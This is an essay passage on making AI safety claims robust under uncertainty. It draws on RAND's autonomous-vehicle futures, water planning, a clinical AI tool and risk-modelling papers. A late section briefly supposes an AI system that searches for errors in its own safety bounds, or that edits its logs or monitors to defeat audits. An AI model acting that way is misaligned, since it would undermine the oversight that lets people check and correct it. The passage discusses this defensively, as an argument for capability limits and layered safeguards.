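RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a fuller analysis of one AI technology. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves used a model to compare early and late introduction of automated vehicles in 500 futures, which differed in, for example, how quickly people bought the vehicles and how quickly the vehicles improved. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all 500. In one comparison, vehicles that go on sale in 2020 and are 10% safer than human drivers save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect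 vehicles, the vehicles save 580,000 lives by 2070.

Kalra also warns that a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life. Since early introduction won in all 500 futures, none of them can contain a backlash that bad. A reader who doubts the futures can build others in an online tool, RAND's *Enemy of Good* (2017). Kalra's spouse co-founded a company that develops automated vehicles, though RAND says that neither the spouse nor the company influenced the research.

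Nobody appears to have run a full study of the wider effects of advanced AI, one that simulates a policy in thousands of futures and searches for the conditions in which it fails.

### Is a robust claim empty, or too strict?

"If p × m stays below 1 in 100,000, the expected number of errors stays below 10" is true by arithmetic, so a critic could fairly call it empty. Triggers can make this worse, because an operator that withdraws its claim whenever an audit goes badly may have no claim in force when the harm occurs, and so may never be wrong.

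The operator can answer this by saying in advance how often it expects to suspend the claim. If its estimates are right, the two audit triggers will together give a false alarm in about one year in six. If the triggers go off in three years out of four, the estimates were almost certainly wrong, and readers can hold the operator accountable for the error. The claim then has content because it comes with measured values of p and m and a forecast that can turn out to be wrong.

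The opposite objection is that a robust standard forbids useful systems. If the operator has to assume that clinicians miss every error, the present tool can never pass. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) favours safety margins and backup measures but concedes that their drawbacks may outweigh the reduction in risk.

A limit on harm also doesn't count the harm a system prevents. Suppose the clinical tool prevents 50 serious errors a year that clinicians would have made without it. Even if clinicians stopped checking and 20 of the tool's own errors got through, patients would still face 30 fewer serious errors a year. In RAND's comparison, waiting for nearly perfect vehicles leads to 520,000 more deaths. But this reply works best for harms that come in small amounts and that people can learn from to improve the system, such as vehicle crashes, and it is much weaker for irreversible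 harms.

Water planners face the same trade-off, since new supplies cost billions of dollars. But a water agency has to manage its river somehow, while an AI developer can decide not to deploy a model or can give it fewer permissions. If no version of the claim holds across a reasonable range, the developer can act on that result, as long as it also counts what people lose without the system.

### Does the range hide the old assumption?

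An operator that replaces "m is 0.1" with "m is between 0.05 and 0.5" still assumes that clinicians never miss more than half of the errors. Governments have made similar choices on a larger scale. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios used in US emergency planning involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards it.

They tried to avoid this by choosing three either-or questions for each kind of crisis and looking for a scenario to match every combination of answers. For loss of control, the questions were whether access to the AI was concentrated or widespread, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had begun to improve itself repeatedly. When several scenarios fitted, they preferred the more severe, so their set leans towards severe cases. They admit that another team would draw up a different set, and that counting every scenario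 equally turns the choice of scenarios into a hidden weighting.

The objection is correct, because any range contains assumptions, but a range is still easier to challenge than a single number. A reader who thinks clinicians may miss 80% of errors can see at once that the operator didn't consider that rate. The operator can also report the boundary p × m = 1 in 100,000, which doesn't depend on the range.

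Climate and water analysts also have to choose ranges, but they can compare them with past temperatures and river flows. No comparable record exists for loss of control over an advanced AI.

### Hard to use, and easy to hide behind

A hospital manager with ten minutes to spare will not work through nine rows of conditions. A long claim can also protect the company that wrote it, because after an accident the company can look for a condition that failed. The operator of the clinical tool, for instance, could blame a hospital because its clinicians missed more than a fifth of the errors. Adding conditions makes it more likely that at least one will fail. If a claim has 20 independent conditions and each has a 99% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is about 82%.

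Mengesha expects related problems with the registry. Companies may file detailed plans that they can't carry out or don't intend to, and everyone may then mistake those plans for real preparation. One proposed remedy is a bond that a company forfeits if it doesn't act when its own trigger is met. Regulators could require something similar for safety claims. They could also make the developer responsible for monitoring certain conditions, so that it can't excuse itself by pointing to a failure it should have noticed.

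The manager doesn't need the whole claim every day. A short version could give the limit, the end date, the two audit results that suspend use, and the name of the person who can switch the tool off. Whoever approves the tool needs to know more.

Barrett and colleagues propose that such decision-makers show they understand the safety argument well enough to explain it, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They would also record what they don't understand and whether it matters. For the clinical tool, an examiner might ask what happens to the number of uncaught errors if the tool's error rate halves. Someone who answers that it must halve too has overlooked the clinicians' role in catching errors. Barrett and colleagues have devised such tests but not yet tried them on decision-makers, so nobody knows how well they work.

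The risk that a company will use its conditions to avoid blame is greater in AI than in water planning. Seven states with competing interests took part in the Colorado River study and could check each other's assumptions. An AI developer often writes the claim, collects the evidence and earns money from the deployment.

### Nobody can simulate the social effects of advanced AI

The Colorado River study could simulate 23,508 futures because hydrologists know a good deal about how water moves through a river and its reservoirs. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes comprehensive risk modelling for AI as "still in its infancy", and notes that people often develop scenarios and risk estimates separately. An analyst can't use PRIM to find a failure region without a model to run.

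Researchers have tried some substitutes. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses a language model as a panel of five judges to rate scenarios in which generative AI harms the American media in 2029. The panel scores each scenario for severity, magnitude and plausibility, and the researchers look for the model whose ratings best match people's. This sorts many scenarios quickly. But a good match shows only that the model makes the same guesses as people, whose guesses about 2029 can't be checked yet.

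*Dark Speculation* (2025) combines speculative scenarios with insurance underwriting, in which specialists estimate possible losses. In its mathematical model, repeating this process can give more complete and better calibrated estimates than relying on past events alone. The result depends on assumptions about the cost of producing and evaluating the scenarios, and it doesn't show that real underwriters could price an AI catastrophe.

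A better reply is that many safety claims don't need a simulation of society. The clinical tool's model, for example, is a single line. For a claim about internal use, a developer would need a model of its own code reviews, permissions and monitors, which it could check against its records. The developer could then vary the number of harmful attempts from 1 to 1,000 and report where the claim fails, without deciding which number is right.

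This reply doesn't help with claims about AI's effects on elections, employment or the balance of power between countries. Water planners also struggle to predict politics and demand, but the physical half of their model lets them rule out many futures. AI researchers have far fewer constraints of this kind, so the objection is considerably stronger for AI.

### Errors that someone is looking for

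Unlike a drought, people may look for mistakes in a reservoir's operating rules, and so may an AI system that is trying to achieve a goal. Suppose a world model is wrong about one situation in a million. A thousand random encounters have about a 0.1% chance of including that situation, while a successful search will always find it.

Even a random search can succeed if it is fast enough. A million tries have about a 63% chance of hitting the error. Someone limited to 100 tries a day would need 27 years to make that many, while a program making 100 tries a second would need less than three hours. Limiting the number of tries therefore helps, but an intelligent search needs fewer tries.

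The same thing can happen without any hostile intent. Suppose the operator tests 20 versions of its tool in 100,000 consultations each, and every version has a true serious error rate of 2 in 100,000. There is about a 95% chance that at least one version makes no serious errors in its test. If the operator picks that version, it will believe the tool is nearly perfect, although the version is no better than the others and was just lucky in its test. The operator can correct this mistake by testing the chosen version again on new cases, but retesting doesn't work against an AI that keeps searching after deployment.

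Developers can't expect to remove every error first. *Position* (2025), a paper on preparing AI systems for rare events, adapts earlier theorems to argue that some gap between an AI agent's model and its real environment is unavoidable in complex, multi-step tasks. The argument is about the agent's own model, but the people who write the agent's safety claim have the same difficulty.

*On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* (Gutfraind, 2023) collects more than 110 strategies from many fields, with a separate category for dealing with adaptive opponents such as business rivals, military enemies and adaptive algorithms. Gutfraind recommends considering these strategies when a project faces malicious insiders or "out-of-control reasoning systems".

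The main consequence for a safety claim is that figures based on how often something happens by chance stop being reliable. If a box covers 83% of the sampled failures, an attacker can target the other 17%. The per-step bound (1 − ε)^n also fails, because a search raises the chance of an error with every step.

Limits on what a system can do hold up better. If the clinical software can never recommend more than the maximum dose, it doesn't matter whether a request comes from a tired clinician or an attacker, as long as the attacker can't alter the software. The equivalent for a coding model is to deny it access to live systems and to its own monitors. An audit is unreliable if the model can edit the logs, and Barrett and colleagues point out that attacks on the assurance process itself can lead to harm.

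Defenders should also search for errors before release. But if a model has 50 exploitable errors and defenders find 90% of them, five remain, and an attacker needs only one. Gutfraind lists measures that limit the damage without anyone having to predict the event, such as several layers of barriers and systems that contain a fault automatically. A developer that relies on such measures can make a claim about how much harm an undiscovered error could do, which is easier to defend than a claim that no such error exists.
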